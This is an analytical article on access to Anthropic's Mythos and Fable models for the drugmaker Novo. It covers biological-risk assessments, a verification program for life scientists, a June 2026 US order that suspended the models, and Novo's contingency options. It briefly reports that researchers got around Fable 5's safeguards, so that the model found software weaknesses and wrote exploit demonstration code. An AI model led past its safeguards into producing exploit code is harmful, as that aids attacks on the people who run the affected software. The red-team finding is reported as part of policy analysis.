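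Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 had reached the higher threshold. It assessed Mythos 5.1 using automated tests, attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help, and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Outside researchers took part in some of the safety testing of Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic does not appear to have published an independent assessment of the model's biological risks. Anthropic is judging its own product, and a higher rating could bring stricter and more expensive safeguards.

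Approved researchers can get wider access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more professional biology. The first participants had joined by 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, but that model was then available only to a set of American organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's description no longer mentioned the American limit. Neither company has said whether Novo has applied or joined.

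Wider access could be useful to Novo. Nearly half of Mythos 5.1's protein designs bound to their targets in a laboratory test on 12 targets, compared with 22 to 35% in Anthropic's earlier experiment, although the sets of targets differed. But the safeguards may matter more than the choice of model. On a 24-hour protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%, so Novo might get most of the benefit from Opus with relaxed restrictions.

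Anthropic's staff could use Mythos for biology before most customers could. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says its results came partly from Mythos models, at a time when the company blocked life-science research in its most capable model. This may be reasonable, since Anthropic can supervise its staff more closely than its customers. It also means that Anthropic, which has its own drug programme, controls when other drugmakers get its most capable model.

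### The US order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent it in a letter.

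Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after a 19-day interruption.

The order concerned cybersecurity, not biology. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often.

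Most of the public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. The government also had reason to be cautious, because it had learned within days of the launch that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking capabilities, and it couldn't be sure how far the problem went. A pause of a few weeks is easier to reverse than a serious cyberattack. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts.

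Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to limit the danger, since an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal can. The order also put the same restriction on a chemist at Novo as on a hostile government. If Anthropic's tests correctly showed that older models could do the same things, the order prevented very little harm.

### What a Danish company can do about it

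The interruption ended eleven weeks before Novo and Anthropic announced their agreement, so Novo knew the risk. In a 12-year drug programme, losing a model for 19 days would hardly matter if scientists could continue with an older one. It would matter more to a team finishing an application for approval, or to engineers whose AI agents maintained software that a factory needed. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend access without liability, so Novo would bear any losses itself unless it negotiated better terms.

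A future order might bar only foreign nationals from using the models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that companies using such models need to consider whether to check their users' nationality. At Novo, an American statistician in New Jersey might keep access while her project colleagues in Denmark, and a Danish colleague at the next desk, lost it.

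Using several suppliers helps only partly, because OpenAI and AWS are American too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. If an order targeted one company, Novo could still use the others, but a rule for the most capable American models could affect all of them at once.

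Anthropic has also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before a broad release. The testing could prevent another sudden shutdown by finding problems sooner, but it could also make Novo sometimes wait longer for a new model.

Novo's best protection would be a model that it can download and run on its own computers, or on the Danish supercomputer Gefion. No supplier could switch that model off remotely, although it might be less capable than Claude. Novo would need it only for the few workflows that can't stop for three weeks. It could run those on the replacement now to find out how much worse the results are before it has to rely on them.
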